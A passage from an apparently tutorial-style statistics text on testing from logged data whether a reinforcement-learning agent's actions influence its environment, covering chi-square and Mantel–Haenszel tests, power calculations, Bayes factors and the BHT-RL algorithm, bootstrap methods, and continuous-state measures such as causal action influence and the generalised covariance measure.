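| Short | 1 | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| Long | 0 | 72 | 36 | 50% |
| Long | 1 | 216 | 108 | 50% |

When the queue is short, it becomes long on 144 of 400 visits, or 36%. If the action made no difference, each action would have about 72 visits that led to a long queue and 128 that did not. All four observed counts differ from these by 12, so

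X²(short) = 12²/72 + 12²/72 + 12²/128 + 12²/128 = 6.25.

With two actions and two next states, the statistic has one degree of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.012. When the queue is long, both actions lead to each next state in the same proportion, so X²(long) = 0. The test of the full null adds the statistics for the two states, which gives 6.25 on two degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.044.

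The smaller p-value is valid only if the analyst decided to test the short queue alone before seeing the counts. Otherwise the null hypothesis is that actions have no effect in either state, and the p-value to report is 0.044. The analyst then narrowly rejects autonomy at the 5% level.

When the queue is short, action 1 raises the chance of a long queue by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 21. When the queue is long, the estimated difference is exactly zero, but the interval runs from −13 to +13, so the log doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for the short queue.

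Ku, Kupperman and Kullback (1962) used information theory to build tests for the same hypotheses. To calculate a statistic of this kind, multiply each observed count by the logarithm of its ratio to the expected count, add up the results, and double the sum. This gives 6.27 for the short queue. The two versions generally agree closely when the counts are large.

As in the umbrella example, the analyst has to compare actions within the same state. Even if both actions turned a short queue into a long one 36% of the time, a long queue would follow 40% of the uses of action 0 and 43% of the uses of action 1, because the software uses action 1 more often when the queue is already long.

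Software can introduce the same mistake. PySAL's *giddy.markov.homogeneity* tests whether several "regimes" share the same transition probabilities, and an analyst can use the actions as the regimes. But packages may count degrees of freedom differently. A user reported on GitHub that a similar function in an R package gave 35 degrees of freedom for an example with six-state chains, where the manual gave 30. Comparing the transition probabilities of two six-state chains should give 6 × 5 = 30 degrees of freedom. A test with 35 compares how often each of the 36 combinations of current and next state occurs, so it also tests whether the chains differ in how often they visit each state.

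For an agent's log, that extra comparison tests only whether the policy chooses actions differently in different states. The support desk's software chooses action 1 half the time when the queue is short and three quarters of the time when it is long. Testing this difference alone gives a chi-square statistic of about 44, which is not evidence about whether the actions affect the queue.

### How many visits a test needs

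For two actions that lead to some next state with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the number of visits per action that gives 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The first number is the rejection threshold in standard errors, and the second is how far the true effect must exceed that threshold for the test to detect the effect 80% of the time.

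For the short queue, with p₀ = 0.30 and p₁ = 0.42, the formula gives 247 visits per action, or about 500 in all. The log has 400, so a test of that state had about 71% power against an effect of this size. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points, such as 35% against 37%, takes about 18,000 visits. An app that makes five decisions a day would need almost ten years to collect that many from one user, even if the user were always in the same state. A single HeartSteps user's 90-day log is too short to detect even the 12-point effect with 80% power.

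These figures assume that the agent chooses the two actions equally often. If it chooses action 1 on only 5% of its visits to the short queue, detecting the same 12-point effect takes about 2,800 visits. The agent chooses action 1 on only about 140 of them, and the rest add to the estimate for action 0, which is already precise.

Including states where the actions have no effect also lowers the test's power. If the effect exists only in the short queue, a test that sums the statistics from both states needs about 600 visits to the short queue for 80% power, compared with 500 for a test of that state alone. With nine unaffected states, each adding one degree of freedom, it needs about 1,000 visits.

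### One combined test or many separate ones

If an analyst tests each state separately at the 5% level, about ten states in an autonomous environment with 200 would appear to respond to the agent's actions by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In the queue example, this raises 0.012 to 0.025, which is smaller than the 0.044 from the combined test.

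Testing each state separately is more likely to detect an effect concentrated in a few states, while summing the statistics is more likely to detect one spread over many. Suppose there are 20 states with one degree of freedom each. If one state has a statistic of 12 and the others each have 1, the average when there is no effect, the total is 31 on 20 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.055. The state with the statistic of 12 has a p-value of 0.0005, or 0.011 after correcting for 20 tests. If every state instead has a statistic of 2, each has a p-value of 0.16 even before correction, but the total of 40 has a p-value of 0.005.

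The combined test is suited to checking whether the agent has any control over the environment, especially if the analyst expects weak effects in many states. The corrected separate tests are better at finding a strong effect in a single state, and they show which state it is. Running both and reporting the better result would raise the false-alarm rate again, so the analyst should choose between them before looking at the data.

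### Small counts

The chi-square approximation can be poor when the expected counts are small. A common rule of thumb is to use it only when the expected counts are at least 5 in four fifths of the cells and at least 1 in all of them.

Rare actions can break this rule even in a long log. Suppose a cold room becomes warm on 700 of 1,000 visits with the heater on, and stays cold on all three visits with the heater off. The pooled estimate of the probability of warming is 700/1,003, so the expected counts for the three heater-off visits are about 2.1 warm and 0.9 cold. The statistic is about 6.9, and the chi-square approximation gives a p-value of 0.008.

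An exact calculation gives a larger value. If the heater has no effect and the policy's probabilities depend only on the current state, the three visits with the heater off are equally likely to be any three of the 1,003. The room stayed cold after 303 of these visits, so the chance that all three are among them is

(303 × 302 × 301) / (1,003 × 1,002 × 1,001) = 0.027.

The approximation overstated the evidence by a factor of three. For larger tables, a permutation test serves the same purpose. It repeatedly shuffles the actions among the visits to each state and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. Neither method is exact for an agent that learns, because its later actions depend on earlier outcomes, so the shuffled orders are not equally likely.

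Another remedy is to merge rare next states. If the probability of each next state doesn't depend on the action, neither does the probability of any group of them, so merging can't create a false effect. It can hide a real effect if the action only shifts probability between states in the same group. Merging current states is much riskier, because it can bring back confounding, as it did with the "cool" temperatures in the previous section.

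### Many states

The number of cells in the table grows with the square of the number of states. The simulated walking app from the first section has 24 states and two actions, so the combined test has 24 × 23 = 552 degrees of freedom if any state can follow any other. That is more than the number of decisions in one user's log.

YoungStatS's *Minimax Estimation and Identity Testing of Markov Chains* (2022) explains that the amount of data needed depends on the number of states, how often the chain visits each state in the long run, and how quickly it mixes. For example, a log of a million steps contains little information about a state that the agent enters ten times.

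Knowledge of the environment can shrink the table by ruling out some transitions. Suppose the 24 states are queue lengths from 0 to 23, and the length changes by at most one per step. Each length then has three possible next states, except the shortest and longest, which have two. With two actions, the test has 22 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 46 degrees of freedom. The impossible transitions add nothing to the statistic, but including them in the degrees of freedom would wrongly raise the rejection threshold from about 63 to about 608.

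The analyst can also test a single feature of the next state, such as whether the queue grew. If the effect probably has the same direction in every state, the analyst can use the Mantel–Haenszel test, which adds up the differences between observed and expected counts across states and then squares the total, so it needs only one degree of freedom for the whole log. In the two-state queue example, the statistic is 3.93, with a p-value of 0.047. With 24 states and a weak effect in each, this test would be far more powerful than a sum of separate statistics. Like Shah and Peters's test, it can miss effects that have opposite directions in different states, because they cancel.

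### Simulating new logs from the old one

Formulas that hold for very long logs may be inaccurate for the log being tested. The bootstrap uses simulation instead. *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2026) adapts this method to agents whose policy may change over time or depend on history.

The method starts with the estimated transition probabilities P̂(s'|s,a) and an estimate of the logging policy, the share of visits to s on which the agent took action a. The analyst uses these two estimates to simulate a new log of the same length. If the original log consists of separate episodes, each simulated episode begins in the same state as its counterpart in the original log. The analyst then recomputes the quantity of interest from the new log and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original estimate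 is.

The simulated agent is simpler than the real one because its choices depend only on the current state. Su and colleagues prove that this difference doesn't matter in the limit, since the uncertainty depends on how often the agent takes each action in each state in the long run, not on what determines its choices. The result holds as a single log grows longer or as the number of fixed-length episodes grows. It requires every action to keep a positive long-run share of the visits, which the central limit theorem does not.

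They tested the method on a version of the simulated river from the first section, with two actions. The logging policy tried to swim right, towards the far end, 80% of the time. For each setting, they generated 1,000 logs and simulated 1,000 new logs from each. They checked how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value of a policy, meaning its expected total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. They compared the method with a formula based on the central limit theorem and with a bootstrap that resamples whole episodes. In the table, the random policy chooses each action half the time.

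| Policy and starting state | Steps in log | Steps per episode | Formula | Resampled episodes | Simulated logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, left end | 100 | 50 | 92.9% | 51.5% | 93.7% |
| Random, far end | 100 | 50 | 40.5% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Random, far end | 1,000 | 50 | 92.2% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Best, left end | 1,000 | 50 | 49.7% | 90.5% | 93.8% |
| Best, far end | 1,000 | 10 | 60.1% | 65.0% | 69.0% |

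The new method outperforms the formula most clearly for the best policy at the left end, where the two actions are almost equally good and the analyst must estimate which is better. For the random policy with 1,000 steps, the formula does nearly as well. Resampling whole episodes fails when the log contains only one episode, because every resample is that same episode and the interval has zero width.

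The advantage also depends on how the analyst turns the simulations into an interval. The table shows percentile intervals, which run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated values. A common alternative, the pivot interval, reflects these percentiles around the original estimate. For the best policy at the left end, the pivot interval contained the true value 47.1% of the time, no better than the formula.

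No method did well at the far end with 100 steps, because the agent rarely got there. Simulation can't add information that the log lacks. If the room stayed cold all three times the heater was off, the estimated chance of warming is zero. The room then stays cold whenever the heater is off in the simulation, so the interval for that chance contains only zero, even if the true chance is higher.

These experiments used only a policy with fixed probabilities, so the method remains to be tested on logs from learning agents. They also evaluated confidence intervals for policy values, not tests of influence. To test the autonomous null, an analyst would have to change one step and simulate from the pooled probabilities Q̂(s'|s), which are the same for every action. Otherwise the simulated logs would reproduce any effect that appeared in the original log, and the analyst could not compare that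 log with ones in which actions have no effect. For the support desk, every simulated short queue would become long with probability 0.36 and every long one short with probability 0.5, whichever action the software chose. The p-value would be the share of simulated logs with a combined statistic of at least 6.25.

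## Weighing the two models with a Bayes factor

The chi-square test can reject autonomy but can't support it. Bayesian methods give each hypothesis a probability, so the data can support either one. *A Bayesian nonparametric test for conditional independence* (Teymur and Filippi, 2019) describes this as a particular advantage when conclusions depend on finding independence as well as dependence. But the analyst has to state in advance how probable each hypothesis is and what effects to expect if actions do matter.

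### One set of probabilities or several

Zhang and colleagues compare two models of the logged data. In the null model, each state has one list of next-state probabilities, whatever the action, while in the alternative, each state-action pair has its own list. Both models draw each list independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. It has a positive parameter α for each possible next state. If every α is 1, all lists are equally likely. A larger shared value makes lists with nearly equal entries more likely, and a shared value below 1 makes lists with most of the probability on a few next states more likely.

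Write n(s,a) for the list of counts N(s,a,s') over all next states, and n(s) for the same list added up over the actions. Averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, the probability of a particular sequence of next states with counts n is B(α + n) / B(α). Here B is the multivariate Beta function, the product of the gamma functions of the entries divided by the gamma function of their sum. The null has one such term per state and the alternative has one per state and action. With k actions, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the log is

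K = ∏ₛ [∏ₐ B(α + n(s,a))] / [B(α)ᵏ⁻¹ B(α + n(s))].

This ratio is the Bayes factor for influence. Values above 1 favour influence and values below 1 favour autonomy. The posterior probability that actions do nothing is

P(H₀|log) = 1 / [1 + K · P(H₁)/P(H₀)],

where P(H₀) and P(H₁) are the probabilities the analyst gave the two hypotheses beforehand.

If there is no confounder, the probabilities of the agent's choices are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel and the logging policy doesn't appear in K. The formula therefore holds for an agent that learns from its history and for a log of any length, whereas the chi-square test of Su and colleagues requires a long log and a process in which the influence of the past fades. An action that the agent never took contributes a factor of B(α)/B(α) = 1. For the thermostat that never departs from its rule, K is exactly 1 and the posterior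 equals the prior, as it should when the log contains no information about whether actions affect the environment.

### The queue counts again

With two next states and every α equal to 1, each state's factor reduces to binomial coefficients. In the support desk's log, the short queue became long on 60 of 200 visits under one action and 84 of 200 under the other, so

K(short) = 401 · C(400,144) / [201 · C(200,60) · 201 · C(200,84)] = 2.70.

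The long queue changed on exactly half of its visits under both actions, which gives K(long) = 0.17. The factor for the whole log is the product, 0.46. From even prior odds, the posterior probability that actions have no effect is 1/1.46 = 0.69. The chi-square test rejected the same hypothesis at the 5% level (p = 0.044).

The p-value depends only on how poorly the null fits the log. The posterior also depends on how well the alternative predicted the log, and this alternative predicted it badly.

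In the short queue, the best-fitting pair of probabilities, 30% and 42%, makes the data 23 times as likely as the best single probability does. But the alternative averages the likelihood over all possible pairs, because it doesn't fix the values in advance. Two probabilities drawn uniformly at random differ by 33 percentage points on average, so most pairs fit the data poorly, and the average likelihood is only 2.7 times the null's. *HypTrails* (2014), which uses Dirichlet priors to compare explanations of how people move between web pages, calls this penalty a natural Occam's razor. In the long queue, separate probabilities fit no better than a single one, so the penalty makes the Bayes factor favor the null.

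The size of the penalty depends on α. The table repeats the calculation with three values.

| α | Short queue | Long queue | Whole log | Posterior for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 69% |
| 8 | 3.85 | 0.48 | 1.86 | 35% |

With α = 0.25, the alternative puts most probabilities close to 0 or 1, so it predicts very large differences between actions. With α = 8, it puts them within roughly 12 points of 50%, so a 12-point effect is unsurprising. The same log can therefore favour either hypothesis depending on α, and an analyst who reports only the posterior for α = 1 hides this.

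A better choice of prior can't turn a p-value just under 0.05 into strong evidence, though. *On the Existence of Uniformly Most Powerful Bayesian Tests* (2018) discusses a table of counts with a chi-square statistic of 12.65 on six degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.049. An earlier analysis had chosen the spread of the prior to maximize the Bayes factor against independence, which was still only 2.97.

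### Longer logs make the disagreement worse

Suppose the support desk's log were 100 times longer and the effect in the short queue were a tenth as large (35.4% against 36.6%). The chi-square statistic would still be 6.25 and the combined p-value 0.044. The Bayes factor would fall from 0.46 to about 0.005, and the posterior for no effect would rise to 99.5%.

This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) explains that, in a test of a mean, the p-value depends only on the test statistic, but the Bayes factor also depends on the sample size. As a result, if the p-value stays constant as the sample grows, the Bayes factor against the null goes to zero (*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, 2022). In a longer log, the same p-value corresponds to a smaller effect, and a difference of 1.2 points fits poorly with an alternative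 under which the expected difference is 33 points.

That doesn't make zero the best estimate of the effect. In the longer log, the best-fitting pair of probabilities for the short queue still beats the best single probability by a factor of 23. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) warns about cases like this, where the null beats a vague alternative but loses to various specific ones. A posterior of 99.5% for no effect means that the null is much better than this particular alternative, but it doesn't rule out a small effect.

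A result based on very few visits can have a larger Bayes factor than a result with a smaller p-value. In the earlier example, the heater was off on only three cold occasions and the room stayed cold each time, which gave an exact p-value of 0.027. With uniform priors, the Bayes factor for influence is about 9. This is more than three times the factor for the short queue, even though the short queue has a smaller p-value of 0.012. Three visits can reveal only a large effect, and uniform priors assign high probability to large effects.

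### Letting the effect differ from state to state

Zhang and colleagues define influence as a difference between actions in at least one state, but their alternative model draws separate probabilities in every state. They credit the pooled model to a 2009 paper by Asmuth and colleagues, in which the experimenter chose between pooled and separate probabilities before the study. Zhang and colleagues say they want to learn which option is better in each state, but their formula makes a single choice for all states.

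An analyst can instead allow every pattern of affected and unaffected states. For the queue, three of these patterns include some effect. Suppose "no effect" has a prior probability of one half and the three patterns share the other half equally.

| Where actions have an effect | Factor relative to no effect | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 50% | 47% |
| Short queue only | 2.70 | 17% | 43% |
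| Long queue only | 0.17 | 17% | 3% |
| Both | 0.46 | 17% | 7% |

The Bayes factor for influence is now the average of the three patterns' factors, 1.11, so the log provides almost no evidence either way. The posterior probability of no effect drops from 69% to 47%. The table also shows where the effect probably is, if there is one.

The difference grows with the number of states. If one state has a factor of a million for influence and nine others each have the long queue's factor of 0.17, the product is about 0.11. The single choice then gives a posterior of about 90% for no effect anywhere, despite overwhelming evidence in one state. If the analyst instead spreads the alternative's probability equally over all 1,023 patterns, the factor is about 4,000 in favour of influence.

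More data would eventually correct the single choice too, but an agent may act on the wrong answer for a long time before then. In a state with a real effect, the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows in proportion to the number of visits. In an unaffected state, the factor shrinks only like one over the square root of that number.

A designer may not need to choose between hypotheses. *Nonparametric Bayes inference on conditional independence* (2014) fits one flexible model and measures how far it departs from independence. For the queue, the designer can similarly keep a separate uniform prior for each action and estimate the size of the effect. The posterior probability that the actions differ by more than 5 points is about 93% in the short queue and 45% in the long one. Unlike the Bayes factor of 0.17, these probabilities show that the log contains little information about the long queue.

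### Choosing a method for each episode

Zhang and colleagues designed their test for an agent that is still running. Their algorithm, Bayesian Hypothesis Testing Reinforcement Learning (BHT-RL), combines a bandit method with a planning method. It works in episodes of fixed length:

1. Compute the posterior probability of no effect from all the data so far.
2. Choose the bandit method with that probability, and otherwise the planning method.
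3. Follow the chosen method for the whole episode.
4. Give the new data to both methods and start again.

With a posterior of 0.69, the agent would use the bandit method in about 69% of episodes. Because the choice is random, the agent still uses the planning method in some episodes when the posterior is mistakenly high, unless the posterior is very close to 1. With a prior of 1 for no effect, the algorithm always uses the bandit method, and with a prior of 0 it always uses the planning method.

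In the experiments, both methods use posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment. BHT-RL as a whole is therefore also posterior sampling, with a prior that gives extra weight to autonomous environments, so an existing bound on regret applies. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy. For S states, A actions, episodes of length H and T steps in total, the bound grows roughly like HS√(AT). It applies to the average regret over environments drawn from the prior, so it doesn't guarantee good performance in any particular environment, or when the prior is wrong.

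The switch to a bandit also limits overfitting by shortening the planning horizon to one step until the evidence for influence is strong. Gazi and colleagues describe a related result from 2024, which showed that giving future rewards less weight is equivalent to putting a uniform prior on the transition probabilities. They also note that designers of clinical trials often have to fix the whole learning algorithm in advance. BHT-RL allows this because the designers can specify the prior and the switching procedure before the trial starts.

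If the designer knows that some variables are exogenous, such as weather and time of day in a walking app, the test can leave them out. This assumes that the remaining variables don't depend on the exogenous ones from one step to the next. If bad weather lowers engagement and also makes the agent send fewer prompts, a test that leaves out the weather has the same problem as the umbrella example.

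### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues tested BHT-RL in simulations with 100 repetitions, using even prior odds and α = 1 in the main comparisons. The environments were RiverSwim, the simulated river with six states, and a walking app with 24 states. Each app state combines one of three times of day, one of two kinds of weather, whether the user is engaged, and whether the user has met a step goal. Only engagement and the goal could respond to messages, so the test covered their four combinations instead of all 24 states.

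Each environment had an autonomous version, and a parameter λ mixed the two:

P_λ = (1 − λ) P_autonomous + λ P_controlled.

The autonomous part is the same for every action, so the differences between actions are proportional to λ. In the walking app, a message changes the chance of any next combination of engagement and goal by at most 15 percentage points at λ = 1 and 9 at λ = 0.6. Effects in RiverSwim are much larger.

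The printed probabilities for the app don't match its description. According to the text, messages to disengaged users make disengagement more likely, but in the tables they raise the chance of engagement, for example from 20% to 30% for users who missed their goal. The labels of the two tables may be swapped, which would reverse the direction of the effects but not change their sizes.

BHT-RL had lower regret than the bandit method when λ was close to 1, and than the planning method when λ was close to 0. In most cases it was about as good as the better of the two. It also outperformed UBEV-S and EULER, two earlier algorithms designed to do well in both kinds of environment. Both compute confidence bounds for rewards and follow the most optimistic policy within those bounds. EULER has the best possible theoretical guarantees in both settings, up to logarithmic factors, but Zhang and colleagues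 suggest that its bounds are too loose to work well in practice.

The main exception was the walking app at intermediate values of λ, where plain posterior sampling with the planning method had lower regret than BHT-RL. These effects were large enough for planning to help but too small for the test to detect quickly. For small values of λ, the posterior probability of no effect fell very slowly. When effects are small, the evidence from each step is proportional to the square of their size, so an agent needs on the order of 100 times as many steps at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1.

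The posterior can even move in the wrong direction first. Suppose actions change the short queue's probability only from 35% to 37% and have no effect on the long queue. If the log's frequencies match the true probabilities, and the agent visits the two queues in the same proportions as before, the posterior probability of no effect climbs to about 99.5% after 4,600 visits to the short queue. It returns to 50% only after about 39,000 visits. BHT-RL would spend most of that time using the bandit method.

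The choice of α also mattered in the simulations. When α was very small, BHT-RL needed more data to recognise influence and did worse than the planning method on its own. Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger α in that case. They also ran the algorithm on 100 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. In all of these simulations, however, actions affected either every state or none, so the experiments don't show how the single choice performs when actions affect only a few states, which is where the queue example suggests it would do worst.

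A 2020 workshop version used a prior of 0.9 for no effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the posterior still converged to the right answer in the autonomous, controlled and half-and-half versions of RiverSwim with 25-step episodes. With the same prior, the posterior probability of no effect for the queue log would be 95%.

### Looking at the evidence repeatedly

BHT-RL recalculates the posterior before every episode. Checking the Bayes factor repeatedly doesn't change what it means to someone who accepts the priors, but it can raise the false-alarm rate if an analyst concludes that actions affect the environment as soon as the factor passes some threshold.

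*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) develops tests that remain valid even if the analyst decides when to stop after seeing some of the data. The tests use E-variables, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 under every version of the null. If the null is true and the analyst multiplies these measures together as data arrive, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

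The usual Bayes factors for comparing two proportions can average more than 1 even when the actions have no effect. Suppose there is one visit under each of two actions, with uniform priors. The Bayes factor is 0.75 if the two outcomes are the same and 1.5 if they differ, so it averages 1.125 if both outcomes are equally likely under either action. The average is 1 when the common probability is drawn from the prior. A Bayes factor threshold of 20 therefore limits false alarms on average over the prior, but not in each autonomous environment.

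Turner and colleagues instead compare the actions in blocks of data, with the number of observations under each action fixed before the block begins. An agent that chooses its actions one at a time doesn't produce such blocks by itself. BHT-RL needs a guarantee less, because it never gives a final result and a wrong choice lasts only one episode.

### Changing environments and continuous states

Zhang and colleagues name two main limits of their method. It assumes that the transition probabilities stay constant over time, and applying it to a continuous state would require a model of those probabilities that may be unrealistic in practice.

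*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a partial answer to the first. It develops a test for change in logged data and a way to find the most recent stretch without one. An analyst could compute the Bayes factor on that stretch alone. But the test is for changes in the long-run value of actions under the best policy, so it might miss changes in the transition probabilities that leave those values the same.

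Earlier work covers much of what is needed for continuous states. *A Bayesian Multiresolution Independence Test for Continuous Variables* (Margaritis, 2013) divides the variables into cells at several resolutions and uses Dirichlet priors for the cells, so the answer doesn't depend on one arbitrary way of rounding. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Conditional Two-sample Test* (Boeken and Mooij, 2020) handles the case closest to an agent's log, in which the action is on or off and the state and outcome are continuous. The test repeatedly splits the range of the outcome in two and gives each split a random probability, so the calculation again reduces to Beta functions. It also splits the range of the state and averages over coarse and fine divisions. The Bayes factor then compares one model for all the data with separate models for the two actions, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

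Boeken and Mooij assume independent observations. Their formula should carry over to a log, because the probability of a log is also a product of one-step probabilities, but their simulations don't show how often it would give a wrong answer on a log. Their method also selects one model for the whole range of the state, so an effect confined to a small part of that range would face the same penalty as the effect in the short queue.

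## Tests for continuous and high-dimensional states

A simulated robot arm can have a state of 25 real numbers, and the same 25 never occur twice. So an analyst can't count what followed each action in a given state, but can train a model to predict the next state and measure how much including the action improves the prediction. If actions don't affect the environment, knowing the action can't improve on the best prediction from the current state alone.

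### Measuring what the action adds

Conditional mutual information measures this improvement. For discrete states it is

I(S';A|S) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s,a) Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) log [P(s'|s,a) / P(s'|s)],

where P(s,a) is the share of steps on which the agent takes action a in state s. For continuous states, integrals replace the sums. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two forecasts of the next state, one that uses the action and one that doesn't. If a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the divergence is the average saving from knowing the action.

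A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The weighted average is therefore zero exactly when P(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s) for every state and action that occurs, which means the next state is conditionally independent of the action given the current state. A value of zero doesn't rule out an effect of actions that the agent never took.

The logarithmic version of the chi-square statistic is 2n times the estimated information. For the support desk's short queue it was 6.27 on 400 visits, so the estimate is 6.27/800 = 0.0078 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). Such estimates are positive even in an autonomous environment, where actions do nothing. There the statistic averages about 1, so the estimate would average about 0.00125 nats. An analyst therefore has to know how large the estimate gets by chance.

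The economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that one time series causes another if adding the first series' past to the second's own past improves forecasts of the second. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, applies the same idea to whole probability distributions instead of average forecasts. When all the variables are jointly normal, the two measures agree, and transfer entropy equals half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecast error variance without the action to the variance with it. If adding the action cuts the error variance from 1.00 to 0.96, the transfer entropy is about 0.02 nats.

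Transfer entropy usually conditions only on the past of the affected variable, whereas I(S';A|S) conditions on the full state. So if the weather influences both prompts and engagement, as in the earlier example, transfer entropy from prompts to engagement can be positive even if the prompts have no effect.

### A score for each state

Seitzer and colleagues turned conditional mutual information into a score for individual states, which they call causal action influence. Their method has five steps:

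1. Train a neural network on the log to predict an object's next position from the current state and action. The network's output is a mean and a variance, which define a normal distribution.
2. For a state of interest, draw 64 actions uniformly at random from all those available.
3. Use the network to predict the object's next position after each of the 64 actions.
4. Average the 64 distributions, compute the divergence of each one from this average, and take the mean of the divergences.
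5. If the mean exceeds a threshold, conclude that the agent can influence the object in that state.

The score depends on the size of the effect relative to the uncertainty in the prediction. Suppose half of the sampled actions would push the object and half would leave it alone. If a push moves the object much further than the uncertainty in the prediction, the score is close to log 2, or 0.69 nats. If a push moves it by half a standard deviation, the score is about 0.03 nats.

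Drawing the actions uniformly makes the target of the estimate independent of the logging policy, and the paper's propositions about full support justify this choice. But the network can reliably predict the result of an action only if the log contains similar actions in similar states.

The researchers tested the score in two simulated environments in 2021. In 1DSlide, an agent on a line has to knock an object into a goal zone without crossing the centre itself. In FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm with seven joints picks up an object and moves it. To determine when the agent really had influence in 1DSlide, they simulated the strongest push in each direction and checked whether it moved the object. For the arm, they assumed as a rule of thumb that the agent had influence if the object was within the region the gripper could reach in one step, or if the gripper and object touched.

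They compared the score with three alternatives: the uncertainty in the network's prediction, the attention weight on the action in a transformer (a different kind of neural network), and whether the simulator recorded contact.

| Method | 1DSlide: AUC | Average precision | Best F₁ | Robot arm: AUC | Average precision | Best F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
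| Prediction uncertainty | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Transformer attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Contact | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

AUC is the chance that a random state with influence scores higher than a random state without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged states that have influence, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. F₁ combines precision with the share of influence states that the method finds. The agent had influence in 45.3% of the robot arm's test states, so flagging every state would give an F₁ of 0.62, the same as the transformer's. Contact is a worse indicator of influence than the new score because an arm can be close enough to push an object without touching it.

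The best F₁ is optimistic because it uses the threshold that gives the highest score on the test data. Finding that threshold requires the correct answers, which an analyst with only a log doesn't have.

Seitzer and colleagues also added random noise to the robot arm's observations, in proportion to each variable's normal variation. Average precision fell gradually as the noise increased. Detection was harder on 250,000 steps from an arm that moved at random, largely because the arm had influence in only 3.3% of states. A detector that finds 90% of influence states and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a precision of 94% when influence is as common as in the main test, but only 38% when influence occurs in 3.3% of states.

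In one episode the arm hovered near the object for several steps but the score did not rise, although the rule of thumb indicated influence. The researchers attribute such misses to the network, but acknowledge that the rule of thumb is sometimes wrong too. They also found that neural networks sometimes fail entirely to learn how actions affect objects.

Like a test statistic, the score measures how far the data depart from autonomy, and the analyst compares it with a threshold, but that threshold isn't tied to a false-alarm rate. A network trained on a finite log predicts slightly different outcomes for different actions even if the true outcomes are the same, so the score is usually above zero in an autonomous environment. The excess depends on the network, its training and the amount of data. A low score doesn't prove autonomy either, because the network may not have learned the effect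 of an action that matters. The score is therefore better for ranking states by the agent's likely influence than for deciding whether the agent has any.

### Correlating the prediction errors

The test by Shah and Peters from an earlier section, which they call the generalised covariance measure, does give a p-value. At each step, the analyst multiplies the errors in predicting the action and the next state from the current state to get a product Rᵢ. The test statistic is

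T = √n × (mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ).

If the actions have no effect and the predictions are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects autonomy at the 5% level when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the support desk's log, for example, when the queue is short, the software uses action 1 half the time and the queue becomes long 36% of the time. These averages are the predictions.

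| Action | Queue changes | Visits | Error for action | Error for queue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 84 | +0.5 | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| 1 | No | 116 | +0.5 | −0.36 | −0.18 |
| 0 | Yes | 60 | −0.5 | +0.64 | −0.32 |
| 0 | No | 140 | −0.5 | −0.36 | +0.18 |

The products add up to 12 over the 400 visits and to zero for the long queue. Across all 688 steps, their mean is 0.0174 and their standard deviation is 0.230, so T = 1.99 and the p-value is 0.047. The Mantel–Haenszel test gave the same p-value, and the two tests are nearly identical with discrete states. With continuous states, the analyst replaces the averages with predictions from any suitable learning method.

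The earlier point that neither prediction has to be especially accurate follows from a short calculation by Shah and Peters. Write ε and ξ for the errors that would remain with perfect predictions, and δ and η for the mistakes in the two fitted models. The product at each step is then

(ε + δ)(ξ + η) = εξ + εη + ξδ + δη.

Under the null, the first three terms average to about zero, which leaves only the product of the two models' mistakes. Suppose both models are off by 0.1 in the same direction everywhere, and the products have a standard deviation of 1. The mean shifts by 0.01, so with 10,000 steps T shifts by 1 and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 17%. If either model is exactly right, there is no shift. The tests of the Markov assumption in Shi's survey rely on a similar cancellation, combining a model that predicts forwards in time with one that predicts backwards.

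Using the standard deviation of the products also protects against false alarms when the action and the next state are both more variable in some states than in others. For example, suppose each equals the current state times its own independent noise, and the current state and both noise terms are standard normal. The products then have a variance of 3, but an ordinary partial correlation test assumes a variance of 1 and would reject a true null about 26% of the time in a long log.

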